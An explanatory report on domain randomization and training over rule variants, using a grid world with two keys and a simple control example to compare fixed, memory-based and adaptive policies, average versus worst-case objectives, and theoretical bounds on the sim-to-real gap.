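# Domain randomization and training over rule variants as preparation for environment change

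## What does it mean to prepare an agent for change by varying its training?

Domain randomization trains an artificial agent in many versions of its environment instead of one. Designers choose which features of a simulator will vary (the color of the walls, the weight of an object, the rule for which key opens which door), and each practice run uses new random settings. If the settings vary widely enough, a change after training should look to the agent like another variation of what it has already seen. Most research on the method comes from robotics, where learning by trial and error on a real machine is slow and can damage it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning when an environment's dynamics shift, calls domain randomization the dominant way to deal with the mismatch between simulators and the real world.

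An agent could instead notice a change and adjust to it during use. This approach, adaptation, overlaps with preparation more than the names suggest.

### Agents, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action), a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, so that a slow success counts for less than a quick one. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network, and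 training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. The agent often receives only an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the full state.

Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent is in a room made of squares, with a yellow key, a blue key and a locked door. A goal square behind the door gives a reward. At first the yellow key opens the door, and the agent learns to fetch it. Then the yellow key stops working and only the blue key opens the door. The example comes from *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for testing how agents cope with sudden changes to a grid world.

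Describing training for such a change requires a family of environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a parameter, the context, to the ordinary model. The context can alter the starting states, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. The context can change between episodes but not within one. In Procgen, a suite of video games with algorithmically generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines the level. In a robot simulator, it might be a list of masses and friction coefficients. In the room with two keys, it has two values, "yellow opens" and "blue opens". Each value gives one variant of the environment, and in the cases considered here, nobody tells the agent which variant it is in.

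Write $\xi$ for this hidden parameter, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which training draws it, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in variant $\xi$. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the objective of domain randomization as an average over variants:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. The outer average is the only difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method is easy to add to existing algorithms. The program usually draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each training episode and otherwise proceeds as before, as Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*.

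Because the objective is an average, the choice of $p(\xi)$ can determine which policy training favors. In an invented example, policy A always fetches the yellow key, and earns 1 when yellow opens the door and 0 when blue does. Policy B carries both keys to the door, and earns 0.9 either way because the detour takes time. If the two variants are equally likely in training, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.9, so training favors B. If the blue variant appears in only one episode in a hundred, A averages 0.99 and training favors A, although A always fails in the blue variant. The break-even point is one episode in ten. An agent can therefore still be unprepared for a variant that its training included.

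Muratore and colleagues note that the convention of drawing the variant once per episode lacks a rigorous theoretical justification, though there are practical reasons for it. In their example, resizing stacked cubes at every time step makes them separate or run into each other, so the stack moves for reasons that have nothing to do with physics.

### Appearance, physics and rules

Roboticists usually divide randomization into two types, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) does. Visual randomization varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, while dynamics randomization varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. For this report, it helps to widen the visual type to include layout, such as the arrangement of a game level, and to add a third type that varies rules.

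In the room with the keys, painting the walls a new color changes the appearance, and moving the door changes the layout. Making the floor slippery, so that the agent sometimes slides a square too far, changes the physics. Changing which key works changes a rule. NovGrid includes several other ready-made rule changes: a door that needs two keys, lava that no longer harms the agent, and a pick-up command that works only when given twice.

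Mathematically, a slippery floor and a change in which key opens a door are both changes to the transition function, but they are worth distinguishing because friction lies on a scale. Practice at low and high friction probably teaches an agent something about the values in between, since the robot's motion tends to vary smoothly with the coefficient. There are no intermediate values between a rule that the yellow key opens the door and a rule that the blue key does. An agent that has practised under twenty rules may or may not have learned anything useful about the twenty-first, and distance between rules is much harder to measure than distance between friction coefficients.

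Physical variation can cover only what the simulator represents. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give batteries as an example. A battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which reduces the torque that a robot's motors can deliver. Simulators rarely model this effect, and widening the range for mass or friction does not add it.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to language models that call software tools. It classifies disturbances differently, by the part of the decision process they affect: the observation (typing errors, paraphrases), the set of actions (duplicate or redundant tools), the information relevant to reward (misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed) and the transitions (a tool call that times out or returns an error). Across 21 models, disturbed observations lowered accuracy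 by less than 5%, misleading reward information by roughly 40% and failed calls by roughly 30%. These figures suggest that an agent can be robust to changes in appearance but fragile when its environment works differently. They do not rank the kinds of change in general, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a typing error with that of a timeout.

### Three ways to meet a change

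The simplest response is a memoryless policy that is good enough in every variant. Such a policy acts only on the current observation. Policy B is an example. It carries both keys, so it never finds out which one works and doesn't need to. But suppose the agent can hold only one key at a time, and it tries the yellow key on the door without success. If the scene looks exactly as it did before the attempt, a deterministic memoryless policy will keep trying the yellow key for the rest of the episode.

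A memory-based policy acts on the history of the episode, typically through a recurrent network, whose state carries information from one step to the next. It can try the yellow key, observe that the door stayed shut, put the key down and fetch the blue one. The network's weights do not change while this happens. Tiboni and colleagues write that such policies in robotics infer the dynamics implicitly but are more complex to train.

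The remaining response is to detect the change and learn again, which does alter the weights. Balloch and colleagues tested a simple version on the key swap, using an agent that could not detect the change and just kept learning from reward. The agent trained for 500,000 steps in a six-by-six grid, after which the other key became the one that opened the door. Its score fell to within 0.05 of that of an agent acting at random, which never reached the goal. After one more episode and one update of the weights, it scored 0.22. It then needed around 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before the swap. Balloch and colleagues offer this result as a baseline for better methods to beat. Still, 300,000 steps is a lot for such a small grid, and the memory-based policy would have needed only one failed attempt at the door.

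Relearning also needs a signal, and reward may be unavailable after deployment. Robohub's *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (2021), a post on work by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, describes a method in which part of the network also learns during training to predict which action came between two successive observations. The agent has a record of its own actions, so it can keep correcting these predictions after deployment without reward, and the corrections change the part of the network that interprets observations. The post argues that randomization requires designers to anticipate the changes, while this technique suits an unknown target environment. However, the technique assumes that the agent's perception needs correcting, not its goal. This assumption fits a repainted room, but it is harder to see how better predictions of its own actions would teach an agent that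 the blue key is now the one worth fetching.

Some changes do not lower an agent's reward. If the door stops needing a key, an agent that always fetches one still reaches the goal and collects its usual reward. Balloch and colleagues call this a shortcut novelty, and an agent that detects change only by a drop in reward will miss it.

The memory-based policy involves both preparation and adaptation. Switching to the blue key after a failure is adaptation in the ordinary sense, because the agent gathers evidence about its surroundings and changes its behavior. But the agent learned to switch from training episodes in which the yellow key failed. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot transfer, meaning use in a new environment with no further training, and their definition explicitly allows policies that act on history. Muratore and colleagues note that domain randomization resembles meta-learning,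 which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. They also say the two differ in aim, since the best-known form of meta-learning seeks initial weights that respond well to further updates, while domain randomization tries to solve the task outright.

What an agent can still learn after training depends on whether its weights are frozen. A memory-based policy with frozen weights can tell apart only the variants that training gave it reason to tell apart. If the blue key never worked in training, the network had no chance to learn that it should look for another key when the yellow one fails. An agent that keeps updating its weights avoids this restriction in principle, but it learns slowly and has other drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues observe that in high-stakes uses somebody may have to verify or audit the network, and would probably have to repeat the work after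 every update. They also note that an agent that keeps learning must perform tolerably from its first day to be deployed safely. They see research on the two approaches as mostly complementary.

### From noise to "just another variation"

The idea predates the term "domain randomization". In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics bred neural network controllers in simulation, keeping and recombining those that scored well, and then loaded them onto real robots, where many failed. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to the simulator would help. They used a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They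 then rated, out of ten, how closely each controller's real behavior matched its simulated behavior. For obstacle avoidance, the average ratings were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp task, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

The marks were subjective and there were few runs, but one failure shows how evolution can produce a controller that depends on noise. A controller from the double-noise condition approached the lamp almost perfectly in simulation but was useless on the robot, where it jittered from side to side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, the readings from its two light sensors were both just too low to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold.

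Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, observed that controllers can come to depend on noise that is always present, as they can on any other constant feature of the simulator. Jakobi therefore varied the simulator between trials as well as within them, much as current methods draw new parameters each episode. Features with no counterpart in reality should vary so much that a successful controller has to ignore them, while features that the simulator models roughly should vary a little, so that the controller tolerates the error. Jakobi hypothesized that it then does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is, provided that a reliable controller evolves in it, but too much variation prevents any working controller from evolving. In one demonstration, a Khepera robot had to remember on which side it had passed a light and turn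 that way at a junction. Controllers evolved in a simulator of about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables worked on the real robot.

The name "domain randomization" came twenty years later, in Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated pictures with random lights, camera positions, clutter and deliberately unrealistic textures such as checks and color gradients. On real photographs it was accurate to about 1.5 centimeters. The network reported coordinates and did not choose actions, so the example that introduced the name was not a reinforcement learning agent. Tobin and colleagues credited earlier work that had varied friction, time delays and whole models of a robot's dynamics. They added the name and a statement of the hope that,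 with enough variability in the simulator, the real world may appear to the network as "just another variation".

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) states the hypothesis formally. Domain randomization assumes that $p(\xi_{\text{real}}) > 0$, where $\xi_{\text{real}}$ stands for the parameters of the real world. If the parameters are continuous, it assumes that training has some chance of sampling from a region around the real values where performance barely changes. This supposes that some setting of the simulator's parameters corresponds to reality, which the battery example puts in doubt. In the room with two keys, it means that somebody had thought of letting the blue key open the door before the yellow one stopped working.

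## When is one fixed response enough, and when must the agent work out which variant it is in?

A fixed response can cover a wide range of variants if roughly the same action helps in all of them. A small example from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on target, shows how wide that range can be and where it ends. Let $x(t)$ be the error at step $t$, such as the tilt of a balancing robot, and let $u(t)$ be the correction that the controller applies:

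$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$$

Without correction, the error grows by 20% a step. The number $b$ is the strength of the robot's motor. It plays the part of the hidden parameter $\xi$, since it differs between variants and nobody tells the controller its value. A memoryless controller can set $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$, which pushes against the error in proportion to its size. The constant $k$ is the gain. Substituting gives

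$$x(t+1) = (1.2 - bk)\,x(t)$$

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, and the error shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1. So $bk$ must be between 0.2 and 2.2.

With $k = 1$, one controller works for every $b$ between 0.2 and 2.2, an elevenfold range of motor strength, without detecting which motor it has. Control theorists call a set of systems simultaneously stabilizable if a single controller can keep all of them stable. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) have to assume this property for their method in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, and they note that it holds when the systems are similar enough.

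The fixed gain is slower than necessary for some values of $b$. At $b = 1.2$ the error vanishes in one step. At $b = 0.3$ the factor is 0.9, and the error takes 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size. In that case, a controller given the value of $b$ could use $k = 4$ and finish in one step.

### Where the fixed gain fails

Suppose $b$ can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 2, a twentyfold range. The weakest motor needs a gain above 2 and the strongest needs one below 1.1, so no single $k$ works for both. Changing $k$ shifts the range of $b$ it covers, which runs from $0.2/k$ to $2.2/k$, but that range is always elevenfold.

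A reversed sign is worse. If somebody wires the motor backwards, $b$ changes from 1 to −1 and each correction pushes the wrong way. With $k = 1$, the error more than doubles at every step. A motor with $b = 1$ needs a gain between 0.2 and 2.2, while one with $b = -1$ needs a gain between −2.2 and −0.2. No single $k$ works for both, so training this controller on both variants would not help.

The gain can also fail when something changes that training never varied. Suppose the designers randomize $b$ but keep the coefficient at 1.2, and after training it rises to 2.1. With $b = 1$ and $k = 1$, the factor is now 1.1, so the error grows by 10% a step. A different fixed gain could have handled this change for $b = 1$, since $k = 1.6$ gives factors of −0.4 with the old coefficient and 0.5 with the new one. But to handle both coefficients, a fixed gain needs $bk$ between 1.1 and 2.2, which reduces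 the range of $b$ it can cover from elevenfold to twofold.

### What one test input adds

A controller with memory can deal with the reversed sign. Suppose $b$ is known to be either 1 or −1, and the error starts at 1. The controller applies a test input of −0.5 and measures the next error, which is 0.7 if $b = 1$ and 1.7 if $b = -1$. It then sets $k = b$, and each further step cuts the error to a fifth of its previous value. If $b = -1$, the test input pushes the error in the wrong direction, but only for that one step.

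In practice, random disturbances also move the system and may hide the effect of a small test input. A larger input has a clearer effect but may push the system further off target. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, compare this tradeoff to the choice in reinforcement learning between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows. They add that many controllers track their targets well without identifying the system completely.

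Memory can help even when the controller doesn't identify which variant it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a system in which $b$ is always 1 and the other coefficient is either 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed gain on the current error stabilizes both variants, but the rule $u(t) = -0.21\,x(t-1)$ does. Over two uncorrected steps, the error grows by a factor of 1.21 whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so a correction based on the previous error acts in the right direction in both variants.

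That trick does not work for a motor whose direction is unknown. Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which $b$ is 1.1 or −1.1 and no linear controller works, with or without memory. A linear controller adds up past errors with fixed weights. A controller that uses the test input avoids this limit because it then makes a decision, which is not a weighted sum of past errors.

It is hard to know in advance how much history a controller needs. Fujinami and colleagues note that for three or more linear systems the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. They therefore lengthen the controller's memory step by step during training. On ten simulated pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5, the control cost began to fall substantially only once the controller could use the five most recent states.

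### Memory that rests on a wrong assumption

Suppose the coefficient again rises from 1.2 to 2.1, with $b = 1$, and we use the controller with the test input. The test produces an error of 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6. The controller's calculations still use 1.2, which gives a predicted error of 0.7 for $b = 1$ and 1.7 for $b = -1$. Because 1.6 is closer to 1.7, the controller selects $b = -1$. It then pushes the wrong way, and the error more than triples at each step. With the fixed gain, the error would have grown by only 10% per step.

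Repeating the comparison at every step helps a little, because the controller corrects the sign one step later and returns to $k = 1$, but the error still grows by 10% a step. Better testing cannot fix this, because neither of the controller's two responses works in the new system.

Yet the history is enough to work out both the coefficient and $b$. The errors were 1, 1.6 and 4.96, and the inputs between them were −0.5 and 1.6. These give two equations in two unknowns, with the solution 2.1 for the coefficient and $b = 1$. A controller that estimated both numbers from the history could have removed the error on the next step. Training a recurrent network only with the coefficient at 1.2 doesn't reward it for estimating the coefficient, however much history it can store.

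Control theory has long used both approaches. Robust control designs one controller that tolerates every parameter value within stated bounds, like the fixed gain. Adaptive control adjusts the controller during use, like the controller with the test input. In a standard form that Vernade and colleagues describe, the designer specifies a reference model of how the system should behave, and the controller keeps changing its gains to bring the system's behavior closer to the model's. This method does not need bounds on the unknown parameters, but it assumes that some setting of the gains can reproduce the reference behavior and that the designer knows in which direction each input acts.

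For years, researchers did not know whether adaptive control could do without that last assumption. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every system of a certain linear class without being given the direction in which the input acts, and Nussbaum disproved this in 1983 (*Funnel control of nonlinear systems*, 2020). *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) gives the simplest version of Nussbaum's controller. The controller keeps a running total of the squared error and computes its gain from that total, using a function that swings between positive and negative values with growing amplitude. While the error persists, the total rises and the gain keeps swinging. Once the gain is large enough and has the right sign, the error dies away, so the total stops rising and the gain stops changing.

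This controller handles an unknown direction without a separate test. But *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) reports that Georgiou and Smith later showed it can diverge if the real system has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Much like the controller that assumed 1.2, it can fail when it faces a kind of uncertainty it wasn't built for.

Even an uncertainty that the designers anticipated can cause trouble if the controller relies too heavily on its estimate. An earlier paper, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which a system's true coefficient is 1.05 but the estimate is 1.01. The example penalizes large corrections heavily, so the best controller for the estimate subtracts only about 0.042 times the error at each step, and the error in the true system keeps growing slowly.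 A controller designed for the largest plausible coefficient would have stabilized the system.

### Two keys and one hand

The room with two keys resembles the reversed motor, since the right action under one rule is the wrong one under the other. An agent that can carry both keys needs no memory, but an agent that can hold only one does if a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged, because a deterministic policy without memory would keep trying the same key. A memoryless policy that chose randomly would eventually open the door but would also repeat failed attempts, whereas a policy with memory makes at most one wasted trip.

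This argument depends on the door looking the same after a failed key, because an agent can sometimes infer what it has already tried from its surroundings. In the control example, a wrong push leaves a larger error. A memoryless rule could use this by setting $u = -1.2x$ when the size of the error is between 1 and 2.4, $u = 1.2x$ when it is between 2.4 and 5.76, and so on in alternating bands, each 2.4 times as wide as the last. If $b$ is 1 or −1 and nothing disturbs the system, a wrong push multiplies the error by exactly 2.4. That moves it into the next band, where the rule pushes the other way and removes the error. No single $k$ can remove the error for both values of $b$.

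In general, though, the policy with the best average performance over hidden variants depends on history, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, even though each variant has an optimal policy that needs no history if the agent knows which variant it is in. When there are finitely many variants and some action clearly distinguishes each pair, they prove their guarantee by comparing the trained policy with a simple strategy that takes the informative actions, eliminates the variants that do not fit, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. In the keys example, the informative action is to try a key in the door. When variants may be too alike to tell apart, the proof uses a different argument.

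*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) notes that most earlier work on robustness treated the problem as if the agent could see everything relevant. Treating the variant as a hidden part of the state instead lets a policy with memory identify it within a single episode.

### Average case or worst case

Memory widens the set of policies that training can find. Which of them it favors depends on the objective. Domain randomization maximizes the average return over variants, whereas robust reinforcement learning maximizes the return in the worst variant:

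$$\max_\pi \min_\xi J(\pi,\xi)$$

The two can disagree. As before, policy A always fetches the yellow key, and policy B carries both keys. A third policy, C, tries the yellow key first and fetches the blue one only if the yellow one fails. We assume that the wasted trip lowers C's return to 0.7.

| Policy | Yellow opens | Blue opens | Average if blue opens in 1 episode of 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
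| A: yellow only | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B: carries both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: yellow, then blue | 1 | 0.7 | 0.997 | 0.7 |

C does better on average, and would continue to unless the blue key worked in more than a third of episodes, but B does better in the worst case, however rare the blue variant is. So worst-case training can select a fixed response even when a policy that adapts would do better on almost every day of use.

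Average-case training gives up protection in rare variants. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) calls this unacceptable in many applications where safety or regulation requires good performance even in environments that carry little weight in the average. How much protection is lost depends on how the objective scores failure. In the room, the penalty for a failure is at most 1, so a policy can fail sometimes and still do well on average. In the control problems that Fujinami and colleagues studied in 2025, an unstable system has infinite cost, so a single unstable variant with positive probability makes the average infinite.

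Even then, the two objectives lead to different gains. In the motor example, suppose 99% of episodes have $b = 1$ and the rest have $b = 2$. Suppose also that a random disturbance with a variance of 1 hits the system at every step, and that each gain is judged by its long-run mean squared error. The best gain for $b = 1$ alone is 1.2, which is unstable at $b = 2$. Minimizing the average error across episodes gives a gain of about 1.02, with an error of 1.03 in the common variant and 3.4 in the rare one. Minimizing the worst-case error gives a gain of 0.8, with an error of 1.19 in both variants.

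Worst-case training therefore gives up some ordinary performance, and it depends heavily on which variants the designers include. If they add one in which neither key opens the door, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the objective ranks them all equally. One remedy is to score each policy by how far it falls short of the best possible result in each variant. Fujinami and colleagues do this in their analysis of robust control, though they say they do it to simplify the mathematics.

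Finding the worst case is also harder than sampling. A common method is adversarial training, in which a second network learns to make the environment difficult while the agent learns to cope. In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) describe versions in which the adversary pushes on a simulated robot's body or disturbs its actions. In the strictest formulation, the adversary chooses how the environment responds at each step, after seeing the agent's action. Such an adversary could wait to see which key the agent had brought and make the other one work, so an agent with one hand would never open the door. A real door is unlikely to behave like that, and a policy trained against such an adversary may be more cautious than necessary.

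Training two networks against each other can also be unstable, because each faces an opponent that keeps changing. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) makes this criticism of an earlier adversarial method. It also includes a "soft" version of its own worst-case algorithm, which aims to improve average performance while still considering the worst case.

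The experimental evidence does not clearly favor either objective. Fujinami and colleagues (2025) estimated a three-dimensional linear system from varying amounts of data, using 500 random seeds. With little data, both domain randomization and robust control stabilized the system more reliably than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact. With more data, domain randomization caught up with that controller, while robust control improved more slowly. But they could not prove domain randomization's advantage with little data, because they could not rule out a controller that performs well across most of the range but very badly near the true system.

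*On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) reports that caution hurt performance in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Before each move, the planner tried many candidate actions in several randomized models. Ranking candidates by their worst result generally performed worst, and got worse as the number of models grew. Ranking by the average fell between that and ranking by the best result. The paper tentatively suggests that because most candidates in such a task achieve nothing, one that succeeds in even a single model helps direct the planner's search, and worst-case ranking discards that information.

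## What do the mathematical guarantees promise, and on what conditions?

The policy with the best average return can still do badly in a particular variant, as policy A does when the blue key rarely works. Chen and colleagues prove limits on how badly the policy with the best average can do in the variant that turns out to be real.

They describe domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process, which is a set of $M$ variants together with a distribution over them. The variants have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition functions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps in one hidden variant. In the room with two keys, $M = 2$. The quantity of interest is the sim-to-real gap, the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the real environment:

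$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\xi_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi,\xi_{\text{real}})$$

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is never more than $H$.

The main theorems assume that the real environment is one of the variants in the set. They also assume that training draws all variants equally often and finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use history. Finally, they assume that in every variant the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, so it can recover from mistakes.

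For an agent that faces change, the most restrictive assumption is that the training variants cover the real environment. If no training variant lets the blue key open the door, the theorems do not apply after the key swap, however many other variants training includes.

### How the gap grows with the length of an episode

| Variants | Gap over $H$ steps | Growth when $H$ rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
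|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, each pair clearly different | at most of order $(\log H)^3$ | 8 times |
| Finitely many, possibly very alike | at most of order $\sqrt{H \log H}$ | about 45 times |
| The same, for any policy in the hardest cases | at least of order $\sqrt{H}$ | about 32 times |
| Finitely many, but the agent can get stuck | can be of order $H$ | 1,000 times |

Two variants are clearly different if some action, in some state, has noticeably different results in each. Chen and colleagues add up the differences between the probabilities of each possible next state and require the sum to be at least $\delta$. For trying a key in the door, the sum is 2, the largest possible value, because the door certainly opens under one rule and certainly stays shut under the other. With an unreliable lock that opens 55% of the time for the right key and 45% for the wrong one, it is only 0.2.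 The full bound, with $S$ for the number of states, is

$$O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

The unreliable lock therefore raises the bound more than 10,000-fold, though Chen and colleagues say the bound's dependence on $M$ and $\delta$ may not be tight. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) later reduced the growth from $(\log H)^3$ to $\log H$ in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*.

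When variants may be too alike to tell apart, the bound becomes $O(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)})$. The average loss per step still shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer, but the episode may have to be very long before the bound is informative. If $D = 10$ and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, the bound for 2 variants falls below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 7,700 steps. With 20 variants, this takes more than 15 million steps.

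A gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ is sometimes unavoidable. For example, one slot machine might pay out half the time and another slightly more often, by a margin of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. Nobody can reliably tell which is better in $H$ plays. Each play of the worse machine loses about $1/\sqrt{H}$ on average compared with the better one, which adds up to about $\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ plays. Chen and colleagues' general lower bound is of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Apart from the logarithm, it grows with $H$ at the same rate as their upper bound, but it grows more slowly with the number of variants.

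If the agent can get stuck, memory may not help, because the agent may learn which variant it is in only after a mistake it can't undo. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent starts with a choice of $M$ actions. In each variant, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the others lead to states with no reward and no exit. The agent can't tell the variants apart before it chooses, so it has to guess. With ten variants, it loses about 90% of the available reward on average.

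### Comparing the trained policy with a simpler one

All we know about the trained policy is that no other policy has a higher average return, so the proof compares it with a simpler policy.

Suppose this simpler policy loses at most $C$ in every variant. Its average loss is then at most $C$, and so is the trained policy's. The trained policy cannot do better than the optimum in any variant, so it has no negative losses to offset the positive ones. Its losses across all $M$ variants therefore add up to at most $MC$. In the worst case, the whole of this loss falls on the real variant:

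$$\text{Gap} \le MC$$

When the variants are clearly different, the simpler policy is the elimination strategy described earlier, which tests two candidates at a time in the state where their predictions differ most. The best route to that state may depend on the variant, so the policy tries the best route for each of the $M$ variants in turn, giving each $2D$ steps. Each of the $M-1$ eliminations can involve up to $M$ routes, so $C$ grows with $M^2$. The comparison contributes another factor of $M$, which gives $M^3$.

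When variants may be very alike, the simpler policy is more optimistic. It acts as if it is in whichever remaining variant offers the highest long-run reward. If outcomes differ from that variant's predictions by more than chance would explain, it drops the variant and moves to the next best. It may never identify the real variant, but it loses little reward as long as the variant it is using predicts outcomes well.

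Both of these policies need memory, which can prevent more loss in longer episodes. Suppose an episode consists of $H$ trips to the door, with one key per trip and a reward of 1 whenever the door opens. The same key works throughout the episode, and the room looks the same at the start of every trip. On each trip, a memoryless policy takes the yellow key with some fixed probability $q$. On average it loses $(1-q)H$ if yellow is right and $qH$ if blue is right, and one of these must be at least $H/2$. A policy with memory can take the yellow key first, switch to blue if it fails, and lose at most 1. Randomization without memory therefore leaves a worst-case loss that grows in proportion to $H$.

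If some variants are more common than others, the same argument gives a gap of at most $C/p$, where $p$ is the probability that training draws the real variant. In the earlier example with three policies, policy B carries both keys and loses 0.1 under either rule. If the rules are equally common in training, the trained policy can lose at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when blue is right. If blue is right in only one training episode in a hundred, the limit is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1. Of the three policies, training would then choose policy C, which loses 0.3.

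### Infinitely many variants

Friction and mass vary continuously, so training can only draw values close to the real ones. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the trained policy's return changes smoothly near the real environment, by at most $L$ times the distance between variants. Their bound is

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H \log (H \mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon\right)$$

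Here $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability that training draws a variant within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and $d$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure the complexity of the set of variants. The division by $\nu_\epsilon$ is there for the same reason as the division by $p$. A policy with a small average loss may still have a large loss in a small region that contains the real environment.

Suppose training draws five parameters independently and uniformly, and a draw is "close" if each parameter falls within an interval a tenth as wide as its range. The probability of a close draw is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, so the main term is 100,000 times as large as it would be if every draw were close. Even if the term's only other factor were $\sqrt{H}$, the bound would fall below $H$ only for episodes longer than 10 billion steps, which would take more than six years at 50 decisions a second. Widening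 the interval to a fifth of each range raises the probability to 1 in 3,125 but doubles the $L\epsilon$ term.

These figures are upper limits on the loss, not measurements of it. A policy that performed about equally well in every environment would have a small gap even if close draws were rare. Experiments are needed to find out how much wide ranges reduce performance in practice.

Training for the best average can still sacrifice performance in a rare variant. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions and $4H+5$ variants. One action always earns 0.5. The other earns 1 in one variant and less than 0.25 in the rest. Trying the second action even once loses more than 0.25 in each of the $4H+4$ ordinary variants, or more than $H+1$ in total, and gains at most $H/2$ in the unusual one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, even though the agent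 has enough memory to use the result. This policy loses $H/2$ if the unusual variant is real. If the rewards are not noisy, a policy that tried the second action on the first step would lose at most 0.5 in any variant.

The same weakness affects safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) considers problems in which a policy must keep some cost below a threshold. It points out that meeting the threshold on average across simulated variants does not guarantee safety in the real environment, and derives a more pessimistic estimate of the real cost.

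### Can training find the best policy?

All these bounds assume that training finds the policy with the best average return. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, note that finding it exactly is PSPACE-hard even when the variants are fully known, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist. The problem is easier when the variants are separated. For that case, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, and show that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can be much faster.

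A trained neural network will usually fall short of the best average. If it falls short by $\eta$, the comparison argument gives a gap of at most $M(C+\eta)$ instead of $MC$. A small average shortfall could therefore be serious in one variant.

Stronger results exist for linear systems like the motor example. The standard problem is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the controller minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, reaches the best memoryless controller for a finite sample of systems. Fujinami and colleagues extended this in 2026 to controllers that use a fixed number of past states. Their proof requires the sampled systems to be close to one another, and it requires a starting controller that stabilizes all of them and keeps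 the weighted sum within eight times its lowest possible value.

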